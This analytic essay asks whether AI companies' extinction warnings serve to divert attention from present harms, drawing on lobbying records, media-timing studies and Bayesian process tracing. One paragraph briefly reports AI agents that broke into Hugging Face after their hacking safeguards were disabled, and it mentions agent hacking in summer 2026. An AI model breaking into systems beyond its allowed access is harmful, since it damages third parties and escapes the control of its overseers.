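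A company that encourages officials to think of its products as weapons can expect them to treat the products that way, which can hurt the company more than it intended. On 12 June 2026 the American government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had already been released. The order doesn't show that Anthropic's warnings caused the restriction.

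Ball also raises the possibility that warnings of runaway AI move blame from a company to its software. Many reports said the agents that broke into Hugging Face had "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards against hacking and accidentally left the agents a route to the internet. In her view, OpenAI simply lacked proper security. If a company encouraged the "rogue" account so that people would overlook its negligence, that would be deliberate diversion, although a company that says it can't control its own product is still open to blame. Ball shows that people used this language, but not that OpenAI chose it for that reason.

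### Opposing a law on catastrophe

A company's response to a bill that might cost it money is better evidence of its intentions than its signature on a statement about extinction, which costs nothing and so reveals little. The response is more informative when compared with the company's position on laws about present harms.

California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers of the models most expensive to train to take precautions against mass casualties and other disasters. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year earlier, Altman and Hassabis, who runs Google's AI lab, had called for the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority.

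Critics who think the warnings of extinction are empty can reasonably point to the companies' opposition to SB 1047. The opposition also fits a plan to divert, since someone who raises extinction only to fill up a hearing doesn't want a law about it. But someone who sincerely fears AI can dislike a particular bill, and someone who talks about extinction for publicity would dislike any bill that raised costs. All three would probably have opposed SB 1047, so the opposition does little to show which motive the companies had. It does make it harder to believe that they warned of extinction in order to get strict rules on it.

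Reuters reported in August 2024 that OpenAI supported another California bill, AB 3211, which would have required labels on AI-generated content. So OpenAI opposed a bill on catastrophic risks and supported one on fakes in the same month, the reverse of what we would expect if it were trying to divert attention from present harms. But labels are fairly cheap, and in its 2022 white paper for the EU, OpenAI had already favored a duty to disclose AI-generated content over stricter rules. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI decides which laws to support by how much they would cost it, whichever danger they address.

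Anthropic took a middle position on SB 1047. It first asked for major changes. In August 2024, after the bill was amended, Amodei wrote to Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. OpenAI would not go that far, but one might expect stronger support from someone who thought that humanity's survival was at stake.

### The slowdown proposals of 2026

The September 2026 call for a slower pace could eventually cost the companies a great deal, but supporting it did not commit any of them to stop. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) quotes an expert who thinks an agreement could be harder to negotiate than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. An executive who privately expected the talks to fail could endorse them at little risk. Irving thought the companies were exaggerating the need for coordination, because each could stop on its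 own.

Talk of a slowdown still led chatbot subscribers to bring an antitrust suit, and it came as the public was turning against the industry. Mowshowitz quotes a national poll in which nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development. He also describes lawmakers crowding into a meeting with a leading campaigner against superintelligence to ask how much time was left. This was a bad result if the companies had hoped to keep Congress from regulating them, and it supports Alexander's view that a plot would have been foolish.

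It did not make voters forget about jobs either. In polling by David Shor that Mowshowitz reproduces, 80 percent of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would cause widespread job loss within five to ten years, compared with 64 percent for a threat to humanity's survival.

In November, Amodei made more specific proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wanted mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the labs, and government power to block risky training. He also wanted companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause.

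These rules would place some burden on Anthropic if Congress passed them. The waiting period would affect the company with the strongest model, which in late 2026 might well be Anthropic. But its rivals would have to obey the same rules, and the smaller ones would find outside testing harder to afford. None of these measures deals with discrimination, deepfakes or copyright. A proposal about catastrophic risk would naturally leave those issues out, but the omission would also suit a company that wanted Congress to focus only on catastrophic risk.

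The bill that Anthropic circulated privately is more revealing because the company did not write it for the public. Politico published it on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Amodei's November proposals sounded stronger, but they came after the backlash and may not show what Anthropic originally wanted.

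The leaked bill would also have overridden some state laws, and its relevance to the accusation depends largely on which ones. American states have passed many of the rules on present harms, including California's on deepfakes. If Anthropic's wording would have cancelled laws like these, a bill about catastrophe would have removed protection from people whom AI already harms, and critics could say that fear of extinction had the effect they predicted. If the wording would have cancelled only state laws on catastrophic risk, Congress would have been replacing one set of safety rules with another.

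Anthropic called the wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. A company that pays lawyers to write a federal bill usually thinks about which laws the bill would replace, though careless drafting is quite possible. The revised text should show which state laws Anthropic meant.

### The accusation from the right

Conservatives also accuse the companies of using warnings of extinction for their own ends, usually regulatory capture. Erickson, in *The Resurgent Doomers*, argues that Anthropic is short of cash, wants to sell shares, and hopes that Washington will freeze its competitors before Meta's open models can catch up. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, described Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture". Erickson also credits Sacks and Vice President JD Vance with asking why anyone who believed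 that AI would end humanity would run an AI company. In 2023, Seth Lazar and his colleagues had asked much the same question from a very different political position.

Critics on the left fear that the warnings will help the companies escape rules on the harms they cause now, while Sacks and Erickson fear that the same warnings will produce too many rules. Both could be right if Congress replaced laws on present harms with a law on catastrophe that only rich companies could afford to follow.

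The accusation of capture has some support. Strict rules would be especially hard on the developers of open models, because they can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. But the companies have not obtained the law they would want if the theory were true. According to TVW, Trump chose a voluntary arrangement in which intelligence agencies examine frontier models before release. He also signed executive orders to limit state regulation, while emphasising competition with China, so people who want fewer state rules on AI evidently don't need to warn of extinction.

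Sacks and Erickson have their own reasons to distrust the warnings, so they are no more neutral than Anthropic. Sacks serves an administration that opposes strict rules on AI, and Erickson treats the whole subject as a panic. Their account of Anthropic's interests could still be right.

### Did the warnings raise share prices?

Some critics think the companies issue warnings to raise their share prices. OpenAI and Anthropic had no public share price in September 2026, so researchers couldn't directly measure how much investors thought the warnings had helped the two companies. The share prices of Nvidia, Microsoft and Google's parent company are only a rough substitute.

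AI shares were already falling during the September warnings, as Natasha Lennard wrote at the time. In early November the news site Digital Journal reported a "bloodbath" among technology firms and linked it to fears about AI during the midterm elections. Both falls are weak evidence against the idea that fear of AI is good for business, because many other things affect share prices. By November, for example, investors were also worrying about what a new Congress might do. A proper test would compare AI shares with the rest of the market in the hours after each warning.

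An earlier scare followed a scenario that the research firm Citrini published in February 2026. It was set in 2028 and described AI agents disrupting the entire economy. Zvi thought in *AI #157* that it had directly moved the stock market. Most shares soon recovered, but those of credit card companies did not. Investors seem to have believed that AI would be powerful enough to take business from other companies. This fits the hype explanation better than the September falls do, and it suggests that investors' reactions depend on the kind of danger predicted. They may be attracted by a prediction that AI will replace other companies, but a prediction that governments will have to stop AI gives them a reason to sell.

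## Can the timing of warnings reveal intent?

Critics have twice pointed out that warnings of extinction came at a convenient moment for AI companies. In spring 2023 the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and in September 2026 opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Timing can be good evidence of planning, and economists have used it to argue that governments schedule unpopular acts for days when other stories will fill the news. But the economists compared thousands of days, while the critics have two episodes, and both came just after something alarming had happened in AI.

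### Two suspicious moments

Kayser-Bril makes the argument about 2023. He writes that AI companies saw the AI Act as a threat to their profits, and that in March Musk and other executives called for a pause that none of them observed. He suspects that the call had another purpose, and he thinks it worked. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the wording of the extinction statement and, a few seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. By his account, she was pushing to weaken much of the Act a few months after that.

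This shows that the statement reached a very powerful politician, but it's weak evidence that the timing was deliberate. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 and negotiators did not agree on it until December 2023, so any warning between those dates would have come while the EU was negotiating. A critic could point out that the extinction statement appeared about two weeks before the European Parliament voted on its version of the law, but that was rather late to start changing a long legal text.

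Lennard calls 2026 "a suspicious time" for such warnings because people of different political loyalties were beginning to unite against AI's actual harms. The news stories she links to, on data centres and classroom bans, date from 31 August to 8 September, and on 12 September Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace.

The dates are close, but opposition had been growing for some time, so a warning in July or October would have looked just as suspicious. Lennard also mentions that a senior Anthropic employee had warned the week before that AI might kill everyone, which gave the chief executives a reason to speak that was unrelated to data centres.

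### Had officials never heard of extinction?

To support his argument, Kayser-Bril writes that until a few years ago, policymakers used "AI risks" to mean proven risks. He says that documents from the American government (for example, in 2016) and the European Commission (in 2021) never listed the collapse of society among those risks. If that were true, it would look as if the companies had given officials the idea in 2023.

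He is wrong about the American government. In October 2016 the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the National Science and Technology Council. It describes a scenario in which machines more intelligent than people gain control of critical systems, leaving humans "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". The council added that some influential industry leaders had recently drawn attention to these fears. The idea had reached the White House, partly through industry, more than six years before the extinction statement.

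Kayser-Bril would have been right to say that officials did not act on the scenario. Straight after describing it, the council advised that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy". It thought the government should do almost the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified: deal with existing risks to security, privacy and safety, and invest in research on longer-term risks. President Obama took a similar view in an interview with Wired that autumn. He had talked to people like Musk who feared superintelligent machines, but had told his national security team to worry more about near-term problems.

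The council agreed with private-sector experts that AI able to match people across the full range of mental tasks was at least decades away, and its advice depended on that forecast. Many researchers shortened their forecasts after ChatGPT and GPT-4, so officials had a reason to take the risk of extinction more seriously in 2023 even if no company was steering them.

Judging by the responses to a public request for information, companies weren't pressing the subject on the White House in 2016 either. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reproduces some of them. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, thought "hypothetical fears of rogue AI" came from misunderstanding the technology. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI suggested public funding for research on how AI could learn what its users want, which he expected to matter over the very long term. X, Google's sister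 company for experimental projects, discussed more practical problems, such as a cleaning robot that covers up a mess instead of cleaning it. A Boeing employee gave the gloomiest corporate response, expecting human-level AI to have "ominous consequences".

Kayser-Bril has a stronger case about Europe. The summary of the European Commission's *Impact assessment on a Regulatory Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which accompanied the proposed AI Act, puts AI's new risks under two headings, one for safety and security and the other for fundamental rights. Neither suggests the end of civilisation. But the Commission had already met people who study that possibility. Researchers at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk described many useful discussions with the Commission, including a presentation at an official assembly in 2020. The researchers wanted to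 know how well the law would adapt to new capabilities and risks.

So officials on both sides of the Atlantic could have known about the idea long before 2023, but they took it more seriously that year. The companies may have contributed to that change, but the technology did too.

### How the Olympics hide an earthquake

Both timing arguments hold only if a big story can push a smaller one out of the news, as it can on television, at least. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) opens with two storms in India. The storm of May 1999 reportedly killed 278 people the same day a 15-year-old shot six classmates near Atlanta. American television networks covered the shooting and ignored the storm, and its victims got no American government relief. About a year earlier, a storm had killed 250 people when there was less other news. The networks covered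 it, the American ambassador declared it a disaster two days later, and relief followed.

Two storms prove little, so Eisensee and Strömberg collected data on 5,212 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. The networks covered about a tenth of them, and the American government's disaster office provided relief after about a fifth. They measured how much other news there was by adding up the minutes each evening broadcast gave to its top three stories, and called this total news pressure. On the day a jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of murder, the top three stories took up 16 and a half minutes of a half-hour programme.

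They also used the Olympic Games, whose dates are unrelated to how severe a disaster is. A disaster during the Games was about 5 percentage points less likely to appear in the news and 6 points less likely to receive relief. By their estimate, it would need three times as many casualties to have the same chance of relief as a disaster at another time.

Experiments on individual readers, like Hoes and Gilardi's, would miss this kind of crowding out. If news about extinction reduced coverage of deepfakes, as the Olympics reduced coverage of earthquakes, governments might do less about deepfakes even though nobody cared about them any less.

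The comparison has limits. A news website doesn't have the fixed length of a half-hour broadcast. Extinction and deepfakes are also both stories about AI, whereas the Olympics and earthquakes are unrelated, and covering one story can lead to more coverage of related ones. Eisensee and Strömberg found that the networks were about 7 percent more likely to cover a disaster if they had covered one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days. A warning about extinction might likewise make an editor more interested in the next story about AI, including one about deepfakes.

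### Planning around the calendar

A major event can crowd out other news without anyone intending it, as when the Olympics displace coverage of an earthquake. To find evidence of planning, researchers look for people who knew that a distraction was coming and acted on that knowledge.

*Attack When the World Is Not Watching* (Durante and Zhuravskaya, 2015) examined the timing of Israeli attacks in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict between September 2000 and November 2011. Durante and Zhuravskaya had reason to suspect that the press affected military decisions. In 2002 Moshe Ya'alon, who was about to become chief of staff of Israel's armed forces, said that the army scheduled helicopter operations after dark to make them harder to photograph.

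For each day, Durante and Zhuravskaya recorded whether either side had carried out a deadly attack and how much time American evening news gave to its top stories on other subjects. Israeli attacks were more likely on the day before those stories took up a lot of airtime. That pattern could have arisen without deliberate timing if, for example, an event elsewhere in the Middle East, such as the war in Iraq, affected both the American news and Israeli operations.

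"Attack When the World Is Not Watching?" separated predictable news from unpredictable news. The predictable group consisted of 159 days with events such as American elections and the football World Cup. It excluded party conventions and State of the Union addresses because politicians often discuss foreign policy at them. The unpredictable group consisted of 106 disasters in the United States with high death tolls for their type. Israeli attacks were more likely to coincide with the predictable events, but they had no significant link to news pressure from the disasters.

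This contrast is the study's best evidence that the attacks were timed deliberately. Commanders can schedule an operation for the eve of an event only if they know the event is coming, as with an American election. If the attacks had coincided with big news by chance, we would expect them to coincide with unexpected events too.

Further comparisons supported the same conclusion. The timing pattern appeared for attacks with heavy weapons, which carry a higher risk of killing civilians. It did not appear for targeted killings of individual militants, which the army carried out whenever it had the chance, or for Palestinian attacks. Durante and Zhuravskaya also had analysts code 755 television stories about the conflict to learn why Israel would care more about the next day's news than the same day's. Stories aired the day after an attack showed funerals and interviews with the victims' relatives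 more often than same-day stories did.

Djourelova and Durante (2019), in *Media Attention and Strategic Timing in Politics*, used a similar method to study executive orders from 1979 to 2016. American presidents can sign these orders whenever they like. When the opposing party controlled Congress, five extra minutes of news pressure on the following day raised the chance that the president would sign an order from about 10 percent to 12.3 percent. When the president's own party controlled Congress, there was no such effect. The pattern appeared in orders that were likely to attract criticism but not in routine ones.

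They also used the words in news stories to separate expected subjects, such as campaigns and sport, from surprises, such as accidents and violent crime. Presidents tended to sign orders just before days full of expected news, but not before days full of surprises. Earthquakes, terrorist attacks and mass shootings filled the news but did not make a signing more likely.

Governments can time announcements around scheduled events. Djourelova and Durante describe "the Grid", a weekly diary of coming political, cultural and sporting events that helped Tony Blair's government in Britain plan its announcements. But officials can exploit surprises too. On 11 September 2001 Jo Moore, an adviser in that government, wrote in a memo that it was "a very good day to get out anything we want to bury". She could react to an unexpected attack because releasing a document takes only a few hours. A company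 that repeatedly acts just before scheduled events is therefore probably planning around them, but one that never responds to surprises may simply be slow.

Neither method can show why a government acted on a particular day. A president who signed an order just before an election may have had to meet a deadline, and only the average over many orders suggests a strategy.

### Trump's tweets and the Mueller investigation

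The governments in those studies used news made by others to hide their own actions. AI companies are accused of creating the distracting news themselves, as many people suspected Donald Trump of doing on Twitter. In late 2016, for example, Trump agreed to pay $25 million to settle lawsuits over Trump University. He also repeatedly criticized the cast of a Broadway play in tweets, and people searched Google for the play far more than for the settlement.

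In *Using the president's tweets to understand political diversion*, Lewandowsky, Jetter and Ecker (2020) looked for a regular pattern in Trump's first two years as president. The special prosecutor Robert Mueller was then investigating Russian interference in the 2016 election and possible links with Trump's campaign. For each day, they counted how often the New York Times and ABC's evening news mentioned Russia or Mueller, and how often Trump tweeted about China, jobs and immigration, three of his favourite subjects.

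Each extra ABC headline about Russia or Mueller was associated with about 0.2 extra mentions of jobs, China or immigration in Trump's tweets that day. Each extra mention was associated with about 0.4 fewer occurrences of "Russia" or "Mueller" in the next day's New York Times. The evidence that Trump changed the subject is stronger than the evidence that this reduced coverage, because the fall in coverage narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance in each news outlet separately. It was significant when Lewandowsky and colleagues combined the two.

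Trump might simply have tweeted more whenever there was a lot of news. To check, the researchers repeated the analysis with Brexit, a prominent story that didn't threaten Trump, and found no significant effect. This is weak evidence against that explanation because the Brexit estimate was imprecise. In the New York Times data, it was larger than the estimated response to the investigation (0.028 against 0.012), and the data were consistent with both no response to Brexit and an equal response to both subjects.

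A broader test was more convincing. Researchers searched every pair of words in Trump's Twitter vocabulary for pairs that appeared more often on days with heavy coverage of a subject and preceded a drop in that coverage. For five harmless subjects, including football and gardening, only 2 of 7,425 results fitted this pattern. The rate for the Mueller investigation was 40 times as high.

Lewandowsky and colleagues thought their study's greatest weakness was that something unmeasured might have affected both the tweets and the coverage, and they wrote that they "cannot infer intentionality from these data". The University of Bristol's *Analysis of Trump’s tweets reveals systematic diversion of the media* quotes Lewandowsky as saying it was unclear whether Trump, or whoever ran the account, diverted the media intentionally or by "mere intuition". Someone who dislikes the news may well start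 talking about something more pleasant without thinking about how reporters will respond. King and colleagues could say more about intent in their study of Chinese propaganda because they had leaked emails as well as the dates of posts.

### What else happened in 2023 and 2026?

People who sincerely fear AI tend to speak up when something makes the danger seem closer. Several such events preceded each round of warnings.

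| Warning | Present harms at issue | Other possible triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, late March 2023 | Negotiations on the EU's AI Act | OpenAI's release of GPT-4 earlier that month |
| Extinction statement, 30 May 2023 | The European Parliament's vote on the Act two weeks later | Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and Altman's Senate testimony, both in May |
| Calls for a slower pace, September 2026 | Opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms | Hacking by AI agents that summer and Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September |

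The timing of the pause letter is the easiest to explain without assuming diversion, because its signatories were responding to GPT-4, which had just come out, and asked companies not to train anything more powerful. OpenAI chose when to release GPT-4, so companies did control some of the events that prompted warnings. But Hinton and Coxon decided for themselves when to leave, and both departures drew a great deal of publicity.

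The Future of Life Institute published the pause letter, and another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published the extinction statement. The chief executives could decide whether to sign, but there is no evidence that they chose the dates. The timing therefore reveals less about their motives in 2023 than it would if they had scheduled the announcements themselves.

Amodei chose when to publish his September 2026 essay, which appeared four days after Coxon's announcement. Anthropic had a commercial reason to respond quickly, since one of its researchers had just told the public that companies like it were gambling with everyone's lives. But if he timed the essay for that reason, he was responding to an accusation about extinction, not trying to hide a present harm.

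It's easy to find more coincidences. On 17 September 2026, five days after the essay, a court released the quotations in which people at OpenAI and Microsoft worried about the damage to publishers. Both companies had wanted to keep these documents confidential, so a critic could argue that their allies in the industry were trying to distract the public from the story in advance. However, Anthropic was not a defendant and competes with OpenAI. The critic would also have to explain how Coxon's resignation was part of the plan.

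### How often would chance produce the pattern?

To judge a coincidence, one needs to know how often it would happen anyway. Suppose that news of a present harm breaks in 60 percent of weeks, and that a chief executive gives ten warnings about extinction at random times. On average, six of them will fall in weeks with such news. The chance that at least eight will do so is the sum of the chances of exactly eight, nine and ten:

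(45 × 0.6⁸ × 0.4²) + (10 × 0.6⁹ × 0.4) + 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.121 + 0.040 + 0.006 = 0.167

There are 45 ways to pick eight warnings out of ten, and 10 ways to pick nine. If executives each gave ten warnings at random times, about 17 percent of them would appear to have timed eight or more to bad news.

Chance becomes a much poorer explanation if the same proportion holds in a larger sample. If 16 of 20 warnings fell in bad weeks, random timing would produce at least that many only 5 percent of the time. For 32 of 40, the figure is 0.6 percent.

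These figures depend on what counts as a present harm. Suppose a critic counts six kinds of harm, from discrimination to job loss, and each independently makes news in 30 percent of weeks. At least one would then make news in 88 percent of weeks. If ten warnings were timed at random, eight or more would fall in such weeks about nine times in ten, so that pattern would be worthless as evidence of intent.

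Executives also tend to speak when AI is already in the news, because that is when reporters ask for interviews. Stories about AI's harms are likely to appear in the same weeks. If harms make news in 75 percent of the weeks when executives speak, the chance that at least eight of ten warnings coincide with such news rises to 53 percent, even if nobody planned the timing.

The strength of this evidence depends on the alternative to diversion. If an executive trying to divert attention had a 90 percent chance of placing each warning in a bad week, that executive would place eight or more in bad weeks 93 percent of the time. Random timing would produce that result 16.7 percent of the time, so the likelihood ratio is about 5.6, which is useful evidence of diversion. An honest executive who speaks mainly in busy weeks would produce it 53 percent of the time, so the ratio is only about 1.8, which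 is weak evidence.

Ten warnings may also represent fewer than ten separate events. In a nine-hour period in September 2026, the leaders of four rival labs endorsed slower development. They were reacting to one another, so a statistician should treat their statements as one event to avoid counting a single coincidence four times.

### A study that could test the claim

A fair test of the AI companies would need rules that were set before anyone compared the dates. Otherwise critics could widen the definition of a harm, or defenders could narrow it, until the timing of the warnings supported their view.

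The researchers could start by tracking warnings from the chief executives and policy chiefs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind since January 2022. They would also need a comparison group of people who warn about extinction but have no AI company to protect, such as Yoshua Bengio. If GPT-4 or a hacking incident caused the warnings, both groups should warn more often at about the same time. If only the executives warned more often when their own companies were in trouble, that would be much harder to attribute to shared fear.

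Researchers would then collect everything the speakers said in public, including speeches, interviews and posts that did not mention extinction. For each warning, they would note whether the speaker or a reporter raised the subject. They would also try to find out when the speaker committed to giving the warning. An essay may take weeks to write, and a conference may book its speakers months ahead, so the date a warning appears can be misleading.

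Coders who had not seen the dates of the warnings would list the dates of present harms for each company, using court records, legislative calendars and news archives. They would separate events the company could see coming, such as a trial or the publication of an official report, from surprises, such as a leak or a wrongful arrest. For scheduled events, they would also record when the date became known, because a company cannot plan around a hearing before a judge has set it.

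Votes on AI laws are poor test events even though they are scheduled. A person who sincerely fears extinction has good reason to speak just before parliament votes on AI, and so does a person who wants to distract it from deepfakes. A hearing in a copyright case is a better test event because it gives a sincere person no particular reason to talk about extinction that week.

The study would need two sets of comparison topics, as in the research on Trump's tweets. One set would be bad news that does not threaten the executive's company, such as a lawsuit against a competitor in another industry. If the executive warned of extinction just as often after such news, the company's own troubles were probably not the cause. The other set would be topics besides extinction that the executive could use to divert attention, such as new products, medical cures or competition with China. A company might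 announce a new model to divert attention from a lawsuit, and researchers who counted only warnings of extinction might wrongly conclude that it never tried to change the subject.

The table shows how the number of warnings should change under each explanation, after the researchers adjust for how much AI is in the news.

| Explanation | Before scheduled bad news for the company | After surprise bad news for the company | After alarming events in AI |
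|---|---|---|---|
| Planned diversion | Rises | May rise | May not change |
| Improvised diversion | Little change | Rises | May not change |
| Sincere fear | Little change | Little change | Rises |
| Hype | Little change, but rises before companies seek investment | Little change | May rise |

If companies' warnings about extinction increased before scheduled bad news, that would be the strongest evidence against them, because neither sincere fear nor journalists' choices about what to cover would easily explain the timing. An increase after unexpected bad news would be more ambiguous, since an executive could change the subject out of habit. If a large enough sample showed neither pattern, the case that companies timed warnings to divert attention would be weak, though a company could still divert attention by talking about extinction all the time.

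The sample might have to be large. Suppose that 60 percent of warnings would fall in bad weeks anyway, and that a company trying to divert attention raised this to 75 percent. Researchers would need about 60 separate warnings to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent threshold. Signed statements and major essays since 2023 are unlikely to supply that many, but interviews and social media posts might.

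The same data could show whether the warnings reduced coverage of present harms. Researchers could measure how much coverage a new story about deepfakes loses when it breaks during a World Cup or an American election, and compare that with how much such a story loses in the days after a warning of extinction. To separate the warning's effect from that of whatever prompted it, they would also have to compare the days after a warning with days when AI was equally prominent in the news but nobody well known had mentioned extinction.

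## How should the evidence be weighed, and what would settle the question?

Political scientists use a method called process tracing to choose between explanations of a single event. The arithmetic behind it shows why one internal memo could outweigh everything now known about the AI companies' motives. American judges have developed rules for inferring hidden agreements and purposes. A lawsuit now before them, over the September 2026 calls for a slowdown, might force AI companies to hand over some of the missing records.

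### Four tests for a single case

Altman signed the extinction statement once, in May 2023, so researchers can't study why he signed by comparing thousands of cases, as they can in a drug trial. Process tracing is meant for single events like this. Bennett (2014), in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014*, defines it as the systematic study of evidence from within one case to assess alternative explanations of that case. According to TASO's *Process tracing briefing*, written for people who evaluate education programmes, Stephen Van Evera distinguished four tests in 1997. They differ in how much a researcher learns from finding a piece of evidence and from failing to find it.

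A "straw in the wind" is evidence that barely shifts the odds. For example, Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace a few days after a run of news stories about opposition to data centres. A company trying to divert attention might pick such a moment, but Jacob Coxon's resignation that week explains the date at least as well.

An explanation has to pass a "hoop test" to survive. For example, an executive can't be hiding a harm that doesn't exist yet. The diversion explanation fails this test for Altman's blog post of February 2015, in which he called superhuman machine intelligence a threat to humanity, because OpenAI had not been founded. It passes for the 2023 extinction statement, because OpenAI had discussed deepfakes and unfair hiring in its white paper for the EU eight months earlier. But passing is only weak evidence of diversion, because any large AI company would have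 known about such harms whatever its leaders' reasons for signing.

A "smoking gun" is evidence that nearly proves an explanation, though the explanation can be true without it. An email telling a spokesman to bring up extinction whenever a reporter asks about copyright would be a smoking gun for diversion, but many diversions would leave no such email.

A "doubly decisive" test supports one explanation and eliminates the others. The usual example is security camera footage that identifies a bank robber and so clears the other suspects. The nearest equivalent for an AI company would be a complete record of how its chief executive decided to sign the extinction statement, including drafts, messages to advisers and notes of phone calls. It could prove that he wanted to draw attention away from a copyright dispute, or show that the dispute never came up. Such a record may not exist, because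 people rarely write down all their reasons for doing something.

Evidence can also turn out weaker than it first looks. If a junior press officer suggested the copyright tactic in an email and nobody replied, the email would be only weak evidence that the company deliberately diverted attention.

### From tests to likelihood ratios

In *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, Fairfield and Charman (2017) argue that researchers should replace the four tests with explicit probabilities. To show how, they reworked an appendix to Fairfield's earlier study of taxes on economic elites in unequal democracies. They treat a probability as a rational degree of belief given limited information, so it can apply to a one-time event.

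In these terms, the four tests are different patterns of likelihood ratio. The table gives an example of each, with invented numbers.

| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if there was a diversion | Chance if there was not | Ratio if found | Ratio if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | 98% | 60% | 1.6 | 0.05 |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 0.6% | 50 | 0.7 |
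| Doubly decisive | 95% | 1% | 95 | 0.05 |

A ratio above 1 favours diversion, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. The last column is the chance of not finding the evidence if there was a diversion, divided by the chance of not finding it if there was none. For the smoking gun, that is 70 percent divided by 99.4 percent, or about 0.7.

Failing to find evidence means more when the search would probably have found it if it existed. TASO cites the example of feeling for change in your pocket. If you feel nothing, there is almost certainly no change there, because your hand would have touched it. Lawsuits about other subjects expose only a small part of the AI companies' files, so finding nothing in them is much weaker evidence.

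### A worked case

A reader can combine several pieces of evidence by starting with the odds of diversion before considering any of them, then multiplying by each piece's likelihood ratio. All the numbers below are invented to show how the method works, not to estimate whether the companies are guilty.

Suppose an observer starts with a 20 percent probability, or odds of 1 to 4, that technology companies deliberately diverted public attention from AI's harms. The observer then considers four pieces of evidence in turn.

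| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability of diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 0.25 | 20% |
| Warnings came at convenient times | 1.5 | 0.375 | 27% |
| Private lobbying was at odds with public calls for regulation | 3 | 1.125 | 53% |
| Leaders gave warnings before they had companies | 0.5 | 0.5625 | 36% |
| A partial search found no memo | 0.7 | 0.394 | 28% |

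The final odds are 0.25 × 1.5 × 3 × 0.5 × 0.7 ≈ 0.394. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of 0.394 ÷ 1.394, or about 28 percent.

The lobbying changes the estimate most, but businesses of all kinds ask for lighter rules on their own products, and OpenAI did so in Brussels without mentioning extinction. If self-interested lobbying is equally likely under every explanation, its likelihood ratio is 1 and the final probability falls to about 12 percent. A ratio near 1 seems more accurate, since OpenAI has tended to support laws that cost it little and oppose laws that cost it a lot, whichever danger they address.

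The ratio of 0.7 for the missing memo is also debatable, because it assumes that a memo, if one existed, had a 30 percent chance of becoming public. The earlier example of lawsuits about other subjects implied a chance of only 5 percent, which gives a ratio of about 0.95. With a ratio of 0.95 for the memo, and the lobbying ratio back at 3, the result is 35 percent.

Suppose someone finds a memo stating that the purpose of talking about extinction is to draw attention away from copyright. Replacing the 0.7 with the memo's ratio of 50 raises the probability to about 97 percent, or to 90 percent if the lobbying is given no weight as evidence. If someone instead finds a complete record of the decision with no sign of diversion, replacing the 0.7 with a ratio of 0.05 lowers the probability to about 3 percent.

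### Where the arithmetic goes wrong

Multiplying the ratios assumes that each piece of evidence adds something the others did not. Suppose a critic counted Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 and the three replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis as four separate coincidences, each with a ratio of 1.5. The combined ratio would be about 5.1, which would raise the result in the worked case from 28 to 57 percent, even though the replies add almost no evidence beyond the essay.

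Defenders can make the same mistake. Amodei's arguments with MIRI in 2013 and his interview about safety in 2017 both suggest that he was sincere. But someone who was interested in the subject in 2013 would quite probably still be interested four years later, so the two together deserve less weight than two independent signs of sincerity.

People also disagree about the starting odds, usually called the prior. A critic who has spent years reading the tobacco files may think diversion is as likely as not, while someone who knows many worried AI researchers may put the odds at 1 to 20. The documented cases of corporate diversion don't settle this, because nobody knows how many companies in a similar position did not attempt it. The table shows how different priors affect the worked case.

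| Prior odds of diversion | Result with no memo | Result with the memo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 61% | 99% |
| 1 to 4 | 28% | 97% |
| 1 to 20 | 7% | 85% |

Without the memo, reasonable people can draw very different conclusions from the same evidence, as critics and defenders of the companies have done since 2023. The memo would resolve most of their disagreement.

The prior also depends on what the claim is. It is quite likely that at least one AI executive has at some point brought up extinction to change the subject, because there have been so many interviews. It is much less likely that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind agreed on a plan to do this in spring 2023, and evidence for the first claim may barely support the second.

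A ratio that compares diversion with all other explanations combined can also obscure which explanation gained most from the evidence. Suppose an observer gives diversion a 20 percent chance, sincere fear 50 percent, and ordinary commercial self-interest, which covers both hype and regulatory capture, 30 percent. The observer then learns that a company privately lobbied against rules it seemed to support in public. Suppose the chance of such lobbying was 60 percent under either diversion or commercial self-interest, but 10 percent under sincere fear.

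| Explanation | Before | Chance of the lobbying | Before × chance | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate diversion | 20% | 60% | 0.12 | 34% |
| Sincere fear | 50% | 10% | 0.05 | 14% |
| Commercial self-interest | 30% | 60% | 0.18 | 51% |

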